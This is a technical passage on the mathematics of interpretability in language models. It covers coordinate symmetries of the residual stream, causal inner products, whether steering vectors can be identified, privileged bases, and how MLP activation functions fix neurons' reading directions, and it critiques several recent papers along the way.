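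The matching feature direction is the one that changes gender alone when added to the final vector. Its dot product with the gender reading direction must be positive, and its dot product with the language reading direction must be zero. In two dimensions, suppose the reading directions are (1, 0) for language and (1, 1) for gender, which are 45 degrees apart. The feature directions are then (1, −1) for language and (0, 1) for gender, up to scale. Let M be the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and define the inner product of w and w′ as w · Mw′. The two reading directions are at right angles under this inner product, and M maps each of them to its feature direction. Park and colleagues prove the general result that a causal inner product always maps a concept's reading direction to its feature direction.

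The estimate of M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding's rows. It assumes that, for a word picked at random from the list of tokens, knowing its language gives little information about its gender. An advantage of this estimate is that the resulting angles stay the same under a change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix is transformed too.

The approach removes much of the freedom by adding a standard that does not come from the readers. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on it, notes that the output distribution is the same whichever transformation one uses, so no output could show that a different choice was wrong. For a model that ends in normalization, the ellipsoid of logits already determines the inner product under which all the normalized final vectors have equal length, but independent concepts are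 not guaranteed to be at right angles under it. Any inner product also still allows every rotation of the basis, so the basis has to come from a researcher's list of concepts.

The experimental support is also weaker than it may look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the right angles found among categorical and hierarchical concepts occur nearly everywhere, even where they should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other anyway. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, however, argues that gradient descent can make the ordinary dot product meaningful, with independent concepts nearly at right angles, even though the training objective does not require it.

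*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, the claim that two concepts are at right angles is about the model if only rotations count as changes of coordinates, but not if any invertible map does, because such maps can change angles. Sparse autoencoders also depend on this choice, since their squared error requires a way to measure length.

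### The unembedding as an anchor

This freedom to change coordinates assumes that the unembedding W_U can change along with the residual stream. If W_U is frozen while everything else can change, a change of coordinates A must satisfy W_U A⁻¹ = W_U. When the rows of W_U span the space, only the identity matrix satisfies this, so the coordinates are fixed.

A shared embedding matrix like GPT-2's is a weaker constraint on the basis if it remains trainable, because the whole residual stream can still be rotated. But sharing does prevent rotating the coordinates only after some layer, because the embedding and the unembedding would then need different matrices.

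Oskin (2026) relies on this in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, which inserts a fixed rotation halfway through 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. A network could normally absorb such a rotation into its weights, but Oskin argues that the "tied frozen unembedding" prevents this. The tying matters here, rather than the freezing, because the early layers could move to the rotated frame if the embedding were separate and trainable.

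Oskin also passed the attention output at each layer of the unmodified models through the final normalization and the unembedding, and measured the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. The angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every depth. Oskin concludes that attention writes into a subspace that the unembedding discards. These measurements do not show that, because logits at right angles to the final ones can still be large. If the attention output were in the null space, it would produce no differences between logits.

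In another comparison, Oskin aligned two models trained from different random seeds by their readouts, which matched with an R² of 0.81. The directions for intermediate concepts were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for random orientations. Oskin describes the intermediate frame as a choice the task leaves open. The exact symmetry from the previous section can't explain this difference, because it applies one matrix A to the whole stream. If the two networks differed only by that symmetry, aligning their readouts would align their middle layers as well. They must therefore differ in more than their coordinates, which is possible because similar outputs do little to constrain how the middle layers work.

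Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses a narrower reference direction, the unembedding row of the token the model currently predicts. This direction changes with the text, unlike a coordinate axis. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda splits the residual stream into the component along the prediction direction, two small subspaces containing most of the remaining variation between prompts, and everything else.

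The prediction direction was about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of a right angle, so these angles are no sign that models keep the two apart, though Guda finds them striking. In a more informative test, Guda scrambled the subspace with the most variation at about 70 percent of the network's depth. That subspace is at right angles to the prediction direction by construction, yet the first generated token changed on 64 percent of prompts. This is possible because the winning token must score higher than every other token, and their rows point in other directions. Later layers can also turn a change in one direction into a change in another. A change with no component along one token's row at one depth can therefore still affect the output. Guda acknowledges that the comparison with random subspaces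 is not a clean control, and suggests repeating the analysis with the rows of other tokens as anchors.

### Steering vectors with similar effects

Null spaces also matter for steering, in which researchers add a vector v to the stream to change a model's output, for example to make it more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a successful intervention cannot establish that v is the direction in which the model represents formality, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect.

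The proof replaces the layers after the intervention with their best linear approximation at a given text. The matrix of this approximation is the Jacobian J, which contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream. Under the approximation, adding αv to the stream changes the logits by αJv. If v₀ is in the null space of J, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the logits.

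The experiments used two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, v was the average difference between activations on 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. The experiments compared steering with v alone to steering with v plus a random vector orthogonal to it, using classifiers to score the generated texts. The mean difference in scores, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

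The algebra is correct, but the proof applies only if J has a null space. J has one row per token and one column per stream dimension, so it has far more rows than columns and could easily have no null space. Small singular values are not enough, because the later layers still read those directions, though weakly. J also changes with the text, so v₀ must be in its null space for every prompt on which the two vectors are supposed to be equivalent.

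Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of this null space from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, counting directions with almost no variation as null. But low variation does not show that the later layers ignore a direction, since a network could respond strongly to a push in a direction that its own activations never take. The sample is also too small to show how much the later layers ignore. If each prompt contributes one vector, the covariance matrix has rank at most 199, so at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as null whatever the later layers did. The reported null fractions, 94 percent for Llama and 86 percent for Qwen, also do not match the paper's own formula, which gives about 99 and 93 percent for the ranks it reports. Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that they have not verified that the null space of the covariance coincides with that of the later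 layers.

A vector can have a small effect on classifier scores and still change the logits substantially, as the paper's own measurements show. When the researchers steered Qwen towards truthfulness, v moved the logits by a distance of 113. Adding a vector of the same length at right angles to v moved them by another 118. If that vector had been in the null space, it would have barely moved them.

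The paper instead emphasizes a ratio. It divides the change from adding the extra vector by the distance between the logits under v and those under an unrelated random vector of the same length. The results range from 0.47 to 0.73, and the paper takes values below 1 as a sign of equivalence. But replacing v with a random vector removes one vector and adds another, so the step is about √2 times as long. A linear network equally sensitive to every direction, with no null space, would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71. Qwen's five ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73.

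In another test on different kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so extra noise alone should make it smaller.

A weaker version of their conclusion does not require J to have a null space. Suppose a researcher judges steering by a single score, such as formality. For a small push along v on a given prompt, the change in the score is the dot product of v with a single vector, the score's gradient. The change therefore determines only one component of v, even if the logits respond to every direction. More prompts and scores constrain v further, but they still test only how later layers respond to v. Evidence that the model represents formality along v must come from the activations, such as the average difference between formal and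 informal prompts from which v was computed.

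## Privileged axes and privileged feature directions

Interpretability researchers often describe a transformer's MLP neurons as a privileged basis, and its residual stream as having none. Even without one, the stream may have special directions, because a network can single out directions other than the coordinate axes. Its feature directions are therefore not necessarily a matter of choice.

### What can be privileged

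In 2021, Elhage and colleagues defined a basis as privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with the coordinate axes. They say that a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have a privileged basis, but its residual stream, queries, keys and values do not.

This definition combines a fact about the architecture with a prediction about features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) separates the two. A basis is non-privileged if applying a random matrix M to the representation and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model. If something like an activation function prevents this, the axes are privileged, and the paper calls them neurons only in that case. Features may still not line up with the neurons. A privileged basis is only "a minimal condition" for it to make sense to ask whether they do.

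The rewrite from x to Ax gives a more general test. A rule for picking out something in a network's representation does not depend on the coordinates if, when applied to the rewritten network, it picks out the transformed version of the same thing. "The reading direction of neuron 12" passes, because neuron 12 still exists after the rewrite and its reading direction changes from w to wA⁻¹. "The first coordinate axis" fails, because it picks out (1, 0, …, 0) in both networks, while A usually maps that vector to a different one.

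Several kinds of structure can be privileged, and each leaves something open:

| What is privileged | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate axes | The neurons of an MLP layer | Whether features line up with them |
| An overcomplete set of directions | The 3,072 reading directions of one MLP layer in GPT-2 small | Which vectors represent the features |
| A subspace | The null space of a read map | Every choice of basis inside it |
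| An inner product | The causal inner product | Every rotation that preserves it |

A single privileged direction constrains the feature directions even less than a privileged basis does. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) points out that one preferred direction reduces the symmetry only from O(d) to O(d−1), because rotations around that direction are still possible. Removing the symmetry completely takes d independent directions.

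### Privileged directions without privileged axes

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(w·x) with w = (1, 0), so that it reads the first coordinate. If we rotate the stream by the matrix A with rows (3/5, −4/5) and (4/5, 3/5), and adjust the weights to match, the neuron's new reading direction is (3/5, 4/5), which lies on neither axis. The point x = (2, 1) moves to (2/5, 11/5), but the neuron's input is still 2. The function doesn't favor either pair of axes, but it singles out the neuron's reading direction in both versions.

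The main model in *Toy Models of Superposition* shows the same thing for a whole set of feature directions. It compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Replacing W with OW, for any rotation O, doesn't change the model's output, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The hidden space therefore has no privileged axes. Yet when Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, the five columns of W formed a regular pentagon in the plane. Rotating the pentagon preserves its shape, since WᵀW stays the same and determines the lengths of the five directions and all their dot products.

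Five directions in a plane are too many to form a basis. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conclude more generally that if networks use superposition, no basis makes their activations interpretable, and looking for one is the wrong approach. Finding no privileged basis in the residual stream is therefore not evidence against feature directions of this kind.

The pentagon depends on the ReLU at the output and on the sparsity of the features. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, when features are dense and equally important, nothing privileges the feature basis and the model represents arbitrary directions. So a nonlinearity can help determine directions in a space where it doesn't act, by acting on the output of a linear map from that space. But the toy model's training objective compares each output with a feature that the researchers defined in advance.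 A transformer is given no such predefined features for its residual stream, so the toy model shows only that privileged feature directions are possible there.

Nonlinearities can also favour directions other than the coordinate axes in the space where they act. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) calls the directions that a function's form singles out "distinguished directions". When the experiments moved these directions away from the standard axes and varied their number, the learned representations changed accordingly and tended to cluster around the new directions.

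### Turning readers into features

The toy model uses the same matrix W to write and read features. Elhage and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction corresponds to a feature. A transformer has separate read and write maps, so it has this ambiguity.

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron with reading direction w = (0, 1) and steers the model by adding w to the stream as a feature direction. The earlier shear A leaves this reading direction at (0, 1), so the researcher would add (0, 1) in the rewritten network too. To reproduce the original intervention, however, the researcher would have to add (1, 1). Steering with the neuron's reading direction therefore has different effects on two networks that compute the same function.

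If A is a rotation, wA⁻¹ and Aw have the same entries, so the recipe is at least consistent. Normalization in a transformer rules out most shears, which makes the difference between wA⁻¹ and Aw easy to overlook. But consistency under rotation does not mean that the model represents a property along the same direction it uses to read that property.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) presents a method for erasing knowledge from models. It assigns each group of MLP neurons a read direction in the stream, W_inᵀz, and a write direction, W_out z, where z lists the neurons' weights in the group. The paper describes the read direction as the one that most activates the neurons. This is true among vectors of equal length, so it depends on how one measures length. The write direction doesn't depend on this, because it is a vector that the MLP adds to the stream. However, it represents the MLP's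 output, which may differ from the property that activated the neurons.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) multiplies the unembedding by an average Jacobian from a middle layer to the final stream, which gives one row, or reader, per token. To interpret a direction v, the paper ranks tokens by the product of their row with v, which is the same in any coordinates. It also approximates v by a sparse, non-negative sum of the rows. This approximation treats readers as feature directions, so its result can change with the coordinates.

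*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's direction can be almost at right angles to the direction used to read it. For example, let two features have directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The readers that give 1 on their own feature and 0 on the other are (1, −10) and (0, 10). Each is about 84 degrees from the feature it reads and about ten times as long. The paper also shows that a feature and its reader must be closely aligned if both lengths have to be near 1, a condition that again requires a standard of length. This is because w·v is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so when both lengths are near 1, w·v can be near 1 only if the cosine is.

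With exactly d independent readers, no such standard is needed. If the readers are the rows of a square matrix W, then column i of W⁻¹ gives 1 on reader i and 0 on every other reader. These columns form the dual basis. After a change of coordinates, W becomes WA⁻¹, whose inverse is AW⁻¹, so the columns transform as feature directions should.

Even here, a reader's feature direction depends on the other readers. In the earlier example of language and gender, the readers (1, 0) and (1, 1) had the dual basis (1, −1) and (0, 1). Replacing the second reader with (0, 1) changes the vector paired with the first from (1, −1) to (1, 0).

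With more than d reading directions, there is usually no dual basis. For example, if the reading directions in the plane are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a vector that changes only the first readout must have a second coordinate of 0 and coordinates that add up to 0. Only the zero vector meets both conditions, and it changes no readout. In GPT-2 small, a vector that changes the input of only one neuron in a given MLP layer must have a dot product of 0 with the reading directions of the other 3,071 neurons. If those directions span the 768 dimensions, no such vector exists.

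One could settle for the vector whose readings come closest, in squared error, to 1 on the chosen reader w and 0 on the rest. This vector is (WᵀW)⁻¹wᵀ. For the reader (1, 0) in the example, it is (2/3, −1/3), which gives readings of 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. The formula amounts to defining the inner product of x and y as the dot product of their readings, Wx and Wy.

Later layers can therefore supply an inner product that doesn't depend on the coordinates, but this inner product does depend on which readers one includes and how one weights them. Even the scale of a ReLU neuron's reading direction is arbitrary, because doubling it and halving the neuron's output weights leaves the function unchanged.

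### Function, training and statistics as grounds for privilege

A claim that a direction is privileged can be about the function the network computes, the procedure that trained it, or the statistics of its activations. For example, the function singles out a neuron's reading direction because the neuron's output depends only on the stream's component along that direction.

Training can favour particular axes even when the function does not. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* illustrates this with a training loss that is essentially (x² + y² − 1)², plus noise. This loss depends only on the distance from the origin, so every angle is equivalent. From (2, 1), plain gradient descent moves straight towards the origin. The Adam optimizer rescales each coordinate's step separately, so its first step is equally long in both coordinates and does not point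 towards the origin. If the starting point is rotated onto an axis, Adam's first step points towards the origin.

The training objective can also single out axes. Matryoshka representation learning trains a representation so that its first few coordinates are useful on their own. Rotating the whole representation changes what those coordinates contain, and therefore the loss, even though a later matrix could undo the rotation. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) extends the definition of a privileged basis to cover this case, requiring axes that are both identifiable and aligned with the training objective. A dataset's main directions of variation are often identifiable but may be unrelated to the task.

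Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares activation functions to a processor whose operations act on whole bytes. Such a processor encourages programmers to keep related information in the same byte, and an activation function similarly encourages training to align features with neurons. Only measurements can show how far a trained network follows this tendency.

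Guda uses the direction for the predicted token as a reference. This direction is privileged on two of these grounds, because the unembedding reads from it and there is statistical evidence for a special structure around it. Guda's split of the residual stream also requires an inner product, so rotations preserve it but shears do not.

### Four test cases

| Representation | Function | Training | Statistics |
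|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of a deep linear network | No axes | Adam can favour axes, unlike plain gradient descent | Can show axes that Adam favoured |
| ReLU hidden layer | Neurons | Encourages features to align with neurons | Alignment varies with the task and sparsity |
| Residual stream | Reading and write directions, but no full set of axes | Adam can favour axes | Axes differ from random directions |
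| Trained model after a random rotation | The same directions, rotated | Took place in the old axes | New axes look like random directions |

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start with a deep linear network that computes W₂W₁x. Because W₂ can undo any rotation of the hidden layer, a hidden unit could represent almost anything without affecting the output. The network can still have privileged reading directions if its outputs have fixed meanings. If the first output is the score for "cat", the first row of W₂ is the direction the network reads to compute that score. In a deeper linear network, the rows of a matrix between two hidden layers are not privileged in this way, because the next matrix can undo any mixing of them.

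To test whether later layers could undo a rotation in a ReLU hidden layer, Brown and colleagues took an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy and randomly rotated the inputs to one layer's activation functions. They froze that layer, retrained the layers after it, and then repeated this one layer at a time. Accuracy fell about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random weights, so the learned features depended on how they lined up with the neurons. This does not mean that only one set of neurons works, because when they matched the neurons of networks trained from different random starts, the correlations were no higher in wider networks and usually lower than between two untrained networks.

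A ReLU does not guarantee privileged axes in practice. Elhage and colleagues added one to the hidden layer of their toy model, and many neurons came to represent a single feature. But when they also gave the layer biases, these became positive during training and kept the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. The layer is linear in that range, so one can again mix the neurons without changing the output, provided the mixtures stay positive too. The nonlinearity was unnecessary because the model only had to reproduce its input.

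Computing absolute values requires the ReLU. With three features and six neurons, each feature had one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense, but neurons represented several features when the features were sparse enough. The axes were privileged in both cases, but whether features aligned with them depended on the data.

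**The residual stream.** Apart from the restrictions that normalization adds, the function singles out no axes here, though it does single out the directions that later components read from and earlier ones write to. A statistical test can still show that the axes are unusual. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues treat the entries of a single token's vector as a sample and compute its kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If features pointed in random directions, the entries would look roughly Gaussian, so a higher value is evidence that the axes are special. A vector with a single nonzero entry would have a kurtosis of almost 1,280 at their model's width of 1,280. The trained model's kurtosis was well above 3.

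A kurtosis of 3 would not have shown the opposite, since features that are themselves Gaussian along the axes would also produce it.

When Elhage and colleagues looked at a trained model's activations in a randomly rotated basis, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. If the weights are rotated as well, the model computes the same function and every reading direction keeps its role. The unusual statistics now lie along the rotated copies of the old axes, where a search for heavy-tailed directions could find them. The rotation therefore removes the statistical privilege of the coordinate axes but not that of the directions. The original and rotated models would diverge if training resumed with Adam, because Adam would rescale the rotated model's steps along the new axes.

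The difference between privileged axes and privileged feature directions matters for claims about individual coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* shuffled a model's coordinates and flipped some of their signs, a change that the model's normalization permits. Steering vectors transformed in the same way had the same effects to within 10⁻⁴. But the lists of the ten most important coordinates before and after the change had no entries in common.

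### Axes that recur and axes that carry meaning

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims about individual units that researchers often make together. The first is convergence, meaning that similar axes recur in independently trained models, or even in a model and a human brain. Researchers can test this without interpreting the axes. The second is content, meaning that an axis aligns with an interpretable property such as sentiment or grammatical number. To test this, someone must first specify the property.

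An axis could recur in every model and have no description that people understand. An axis that people do understand could also fail to recur. For example, one model could have an axis for sentiment while another spreads sentiment over hundreds of coordinates.

The same procedure tests both claims. For each unit or property in the target, the researchers use one set of inputs to find the model axis that correlates with it best, then measure the correlation on other inputs. They then rotate the model's representation and repeat the comparison. A rotation preserves all distances between activations, so if the match gets worse, the original axes must have mattered. In the language models they tested, the original axes generally matched the targets better than random rotations did but worse than the best rotation, which is why the title calls them partially canonical.

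de Varda and colleagues stress that a privileged axis in this sense doesn't have to represent a single feature. It only has to carry more information about the target than a random direction does. It also doesn't have to matter to later layers, because both tests use only activations. An axis could track sentiment closely even if every later read map ignored it.

A direction that later layers use may also fail to represent a single meaningful concept. Olah wants a definition of "feature" that includes a car detector but excludes a "car and cat detector", which seems to be an arbitrary mixture. If a neuron responds to both cars and cats, the function still privileges the direction the neuron reads, and no change of coordinates will separate the two.

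## What MLP activation functions single out

An MLP neuron's reading direction is privileged only if no other set of reading directions could produce the same output. An MLP adds Vσ(Wx + b) to the stream, where x is the normalized stream vector, σ is the activation function, and the rows of W are the reading directions. Without σ, one could multiply W and b by any invertible matrix and undo the change in V. The choice of σ determines which of these matrices can still be undone.

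### Which mixtures an activation function allows

A later matrix can sometimes undo the effect of mixing the neurons' inputs with a matrix A. This requires an invertible matrix B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every list of inputs z. Replacing the input weights W, biases b and output weights V with AW, Ab and VB⁻¹ then leaves the layer's function unchanged. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of σ.

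They show that this group is small for any nonlinear σ that acts on each neuron separately, apart from some exotic functions. To see why, differentiate entry i of both sides with respect to zⱼ:

aᵢⱼ σ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢₙzₙ) = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ).

The right-hand side depends only on zⱼ. If aᵢⱼ and another entry aᵢₖ in the same row were both nonzero, changing zₖ would change the left-hand side but not the right. Each row of A therefore has a single nonzero entry, so A can only reorder the neurons and rescale each one.

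A scale λ is permitted if there is a constant c such that σ(λt) = cσ(t) for every t. For ReLU, every positive λ works. For GELU, σ(t) = tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the normal probability from GELU's definition, so the ratio Φ(λt)/Φ(t) would have to be constant. The ratio equals 1 at t = 0, so Φ(λt) = Φ(t) for every t, and therefore λ = 1. Tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, allows both λ = 1 and λ = −1. Godfrey and colleagues do not list the −1 case in their table, but it follows from their theorem, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes the same sign flip.

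| Activation function | Permitted changes to the neurons | What remains open for a reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible mixture | Almost everything |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive scaling | Its length |
| tanh | Reordering and sign flips | Its sign |
| GELU | Reordering | Nothing |

With GELU, unlike ReLU, the length of a reading direction affects what the neuron computes. This removes one ambiguity in the inner product that compares vectors by their readings, though less sharply than the table suggests. For standard normal inputs X and large λ, Godfrey and colleagues estimate that GELU(λX) and λGELU(X) typically differ by about 0.127λ, roughly a fifth of the typical size of λGELU(X).

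ReLU, GELU and tanh single out neurons because they act on each one separately, not just because they are nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues also describe activation functions that multiply the whole vector z by a number that depends only on its length. Rotating z before applying such a function gives the same result as rotating the output, so the function has no preferred axes.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the permitted changes on a small image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one layer's ReLUs and retrained the later layers, as in Brown, Vyas and Bansal's rotation test. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering with positive scaling than after a random rotation. This agrees with the algebra, since the next layer can exactly undo the reordering and scaling but cannot undo the rotation on all inputs.

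They also measured how many units in larger image models matched a concept people can name. In two models without an activation function on the residual output, rotating the units did not reduce this number. This result fits the idea that the preference for individual neurons comes from the activation function, but does not follow from the intertwiner group, which only limits how one can rewrite a layer.

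### Gated MLPs

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which has two read maps, G and U. It computes V(SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is a smooth function similar to GELU. Each neuron thus has a gate direction (a row of G) and a value direction (a row of U).

Write g = Gx and u = Ux, and suppose that one mixes the gates by A and the values by B, and that a matrix C accounts for the effect:

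SiLU(Ag) ⊙ Bu = C(SiLU(g) ⊙ u).

Both sides are linear in u. Comparing the coefficients of uⱼ in entry i gives bᵢⱼ SiLU((Ag)ᵢ) = cᵢⱼ SiLU(gⱼ). Wherever bᵢⱼ is nonzero, entry i of Ag can depend only on gⱼ. Row i of A and row i of B therefore each have one nonzero entry, in the same position, so the gates and values must be permuted in the same way. The nonzero entry of A must be 1, for the same reason as with GELU, but the entry of B can be any nonzero number, because rescaling the matching column of V compensates for it.

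*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) both point out this difference between the two read maps, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the rescaling for the value map. If changes must preserve lengths, only reordering and sign flips remain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* uses this group for gated models. A gated neuron therefore singles out its gate direction, including its length and sign, but only the line along which its value direction lies.

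### From the function back to the reading directions

The intertwiner group does not fully answer the question for a transformer. Its definition requires σ(Az) = Bσ(z) at every point z, but the 3,072 neuron inputs in one layer of GPT-2 small depend on only 768 numbers, so they cover only a small part of the 3,072-dimensional space. A mixture that fails the equation elsewhere might still satisfy it there. The more direct test is whether different matrices W and V, and different biases, could give the same function of x.

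With ReLU, the points where neurons switch on determine which directions are singled out. A neuron with reading direction w and bias b outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space) and a linear function on the other. The layer's Jacobian is constant until x crosses one of these hyperplanes. Crossing to a neuron's active side adds vwᵀ to the Jacobian, where v is that neuron's write direction.

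For example, if w = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the Jacobian jumps by the matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Both rows are multiples of w, and both columns are multiples of v. Any other ReLU layer that computes the same function must have the same jump at the same place, so it needs a neuron that reads along the line of w and writes along the line of v. The argument requires that w and v are nonzero and that no two neurons switch on the same hyperplane, since their jumps could merge or cancel.

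Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used these jumps to recover weights from networks that they could only query. Their algorithm evaluates the network along random lines, finds the points where its slope changes, and fits a hyperplane to each. It then checks how far each hyperplane extends, because a first-layer neuron's boundary is a single hyperplane, while a later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's. The algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

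The jump does not show which side of the hyperplane is the active one. If w and b both change sign, the neuron is active on the opposite side, but the Jacobian changes by the same amount when x crosses. The two versions differ by a linear function, because relu(t) − relu(−t) = t. If several neurons flip together, these linear functions can cancel, as in an example from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*:

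relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + relu(−x₁ − 1) + relu(−x₂ − 1) − 6
= relu(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + relu(x₁ + 1) + relu(x₂ + 1) − 10.

All three reading directions have changed sign, but each still lies along its original line. The example contradicts a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023), according to which a network like this one should allow only reordering and positive scaling.

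Ramakrishnan proves that this is the only further freedom in a layer without idle or duplicate neurons. For a layer with one output and write weights vᵢ, three conditions are enough to exclude it:

- Every vᵢ is nonzero.
- No two neurons have weights and biases (wᵢ, bᵢ) that are multiples of each other.
- No selection of the vectors vᵢwᵢ adds up to zero, whichever signs one gives them.

Any layer that computes the same function with the same number of neurons then has the same reading directions, though their order may differ and each may be scaled by a positive number. Almost every choice of weights meets these conditions. Reversing a direction's sign is even harder in a transformer, because the linear terms have to cancel in all 768 outputs at once.

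GELU has no sudden switch, but a similar argument works. Its second derivative is 2 − t² times a bell curve. Along a typical straight line through the space, each neuron therefore contributes a bell curve, multiplied by a polynomial, whose centre and width depend on w and b. Terms like this with different centres or widths are linearly independent, so no combination of other neurons can imitate one of them. The function thus fixes both the line and the length of each reading direction. The signs can still flip in special cases, since GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t as well. (The intertwiner group misses these flips because they leave a linear term that no matrix B can account for.)

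Mathematicians studied this question long before transformers. In 1992, Sussmann gave conditions under which a sigmoidal network with no superfluous neurons is unique (recounted in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026). In 1994, Fefferman gave conditions under which the function of a tanh network determines its architecture and weights, up to the standard symmetries.

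A deep ReLU network's function doesn't always determine its weights up to the order and scale of its neurons. Grillo and Montúfar prove that almost every architecture has a region of weight settings where it does, but they also construct regions where the weights can vary further even though no neuron is superfluous. In experiments with randomly initialized networks, Grigsby and colleagues found that this extra freedom becomes more likely with depth and less likely with width. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two networks that compute the same function with different numbers of layers.

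Those complications arise for someone who knows only the outputs of the whole network. An interpretability researcher can run each MLP of GPT-2 small separately, so the single-layer results apply. But then the function of each MLP fixes the reading directions, and that is more information than the function of the whole network.

### Two neurons and a rotation

The smallest example has two neurons and one output, relu(x₁) + relu(x₂). Rotating the reading directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Could the rotated neurons compute the same function with new output weights p and q?

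At the point (1, −1), the original output is 1. The rotated neurons receive 0 and −√2, so both output 0, and the total is 0 for any p and q. This input alone therefore rules out the rotation.

If x₁ and x₂ are never negative in the data, the original function is x₁ + x₂, and the rotated layer matches it exactly with p = √2 and q = 0. If the data are also bounded, the rotated layer can produce relu(x₁) and relu(x₂) as two separate outputs. A large enough bias keeps the second rotated neuron active on every input, so both rotated neurons act linearly and the output matrix can undo the rotation.

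The ReLU is present in both cases, but it constrains the reading directions only if the data include points where it is active and points where it is inactive. Theorems about what the function determines usually assume that it can be evaluated at any input, including residual stream vectors that no text produces.

In principle, GELU avoids this problem because it is not exactly linear on any interval, and its values on a small interval determine it everywhere. In practice, it can be so close to linear that the difference is negligible. Its second derivative is about 0.8 at zero but only about −0.00003 at 5, so neurons whose inputs stay around 5 could be mixed with almost no error. So how much the activation functions constrain a trained model depends on how far its MLPs are from linear on real text.

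### Recovering reading directions from curvature

For smooth activation functions, second derivatives take over the role of the jumps. Let F(x) be a single number computed linearly from the layer's output, so that F(x) = Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), plus a constant. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

H(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ, with cᵢ = vᵢσ″(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

One Hessian is not enough to determine the reading directions. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both coefficients are 1, then H is the identity matrix, but so is the Hessian for any other pair of perpendicular directions of length 1. When all the coefficients are positive, a Hessian provides only an inner product, which does not rule out rotations of those directions.

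At another point x, the coefficients change but the reading directions do not. For example, suppose the reading directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are not perpendicular. Coefficients 1 and 1 give a Hessian H₁ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and coefficients 1 and 2 give H₂ with rows (3, 2) and (2, 2). The product H₂H₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). Its eigenvectors, the vectors it only stretches, are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the reading directions. The stretching factors, 1 and 2, are the ratios of the coefficients in H₂ to those in H₁.

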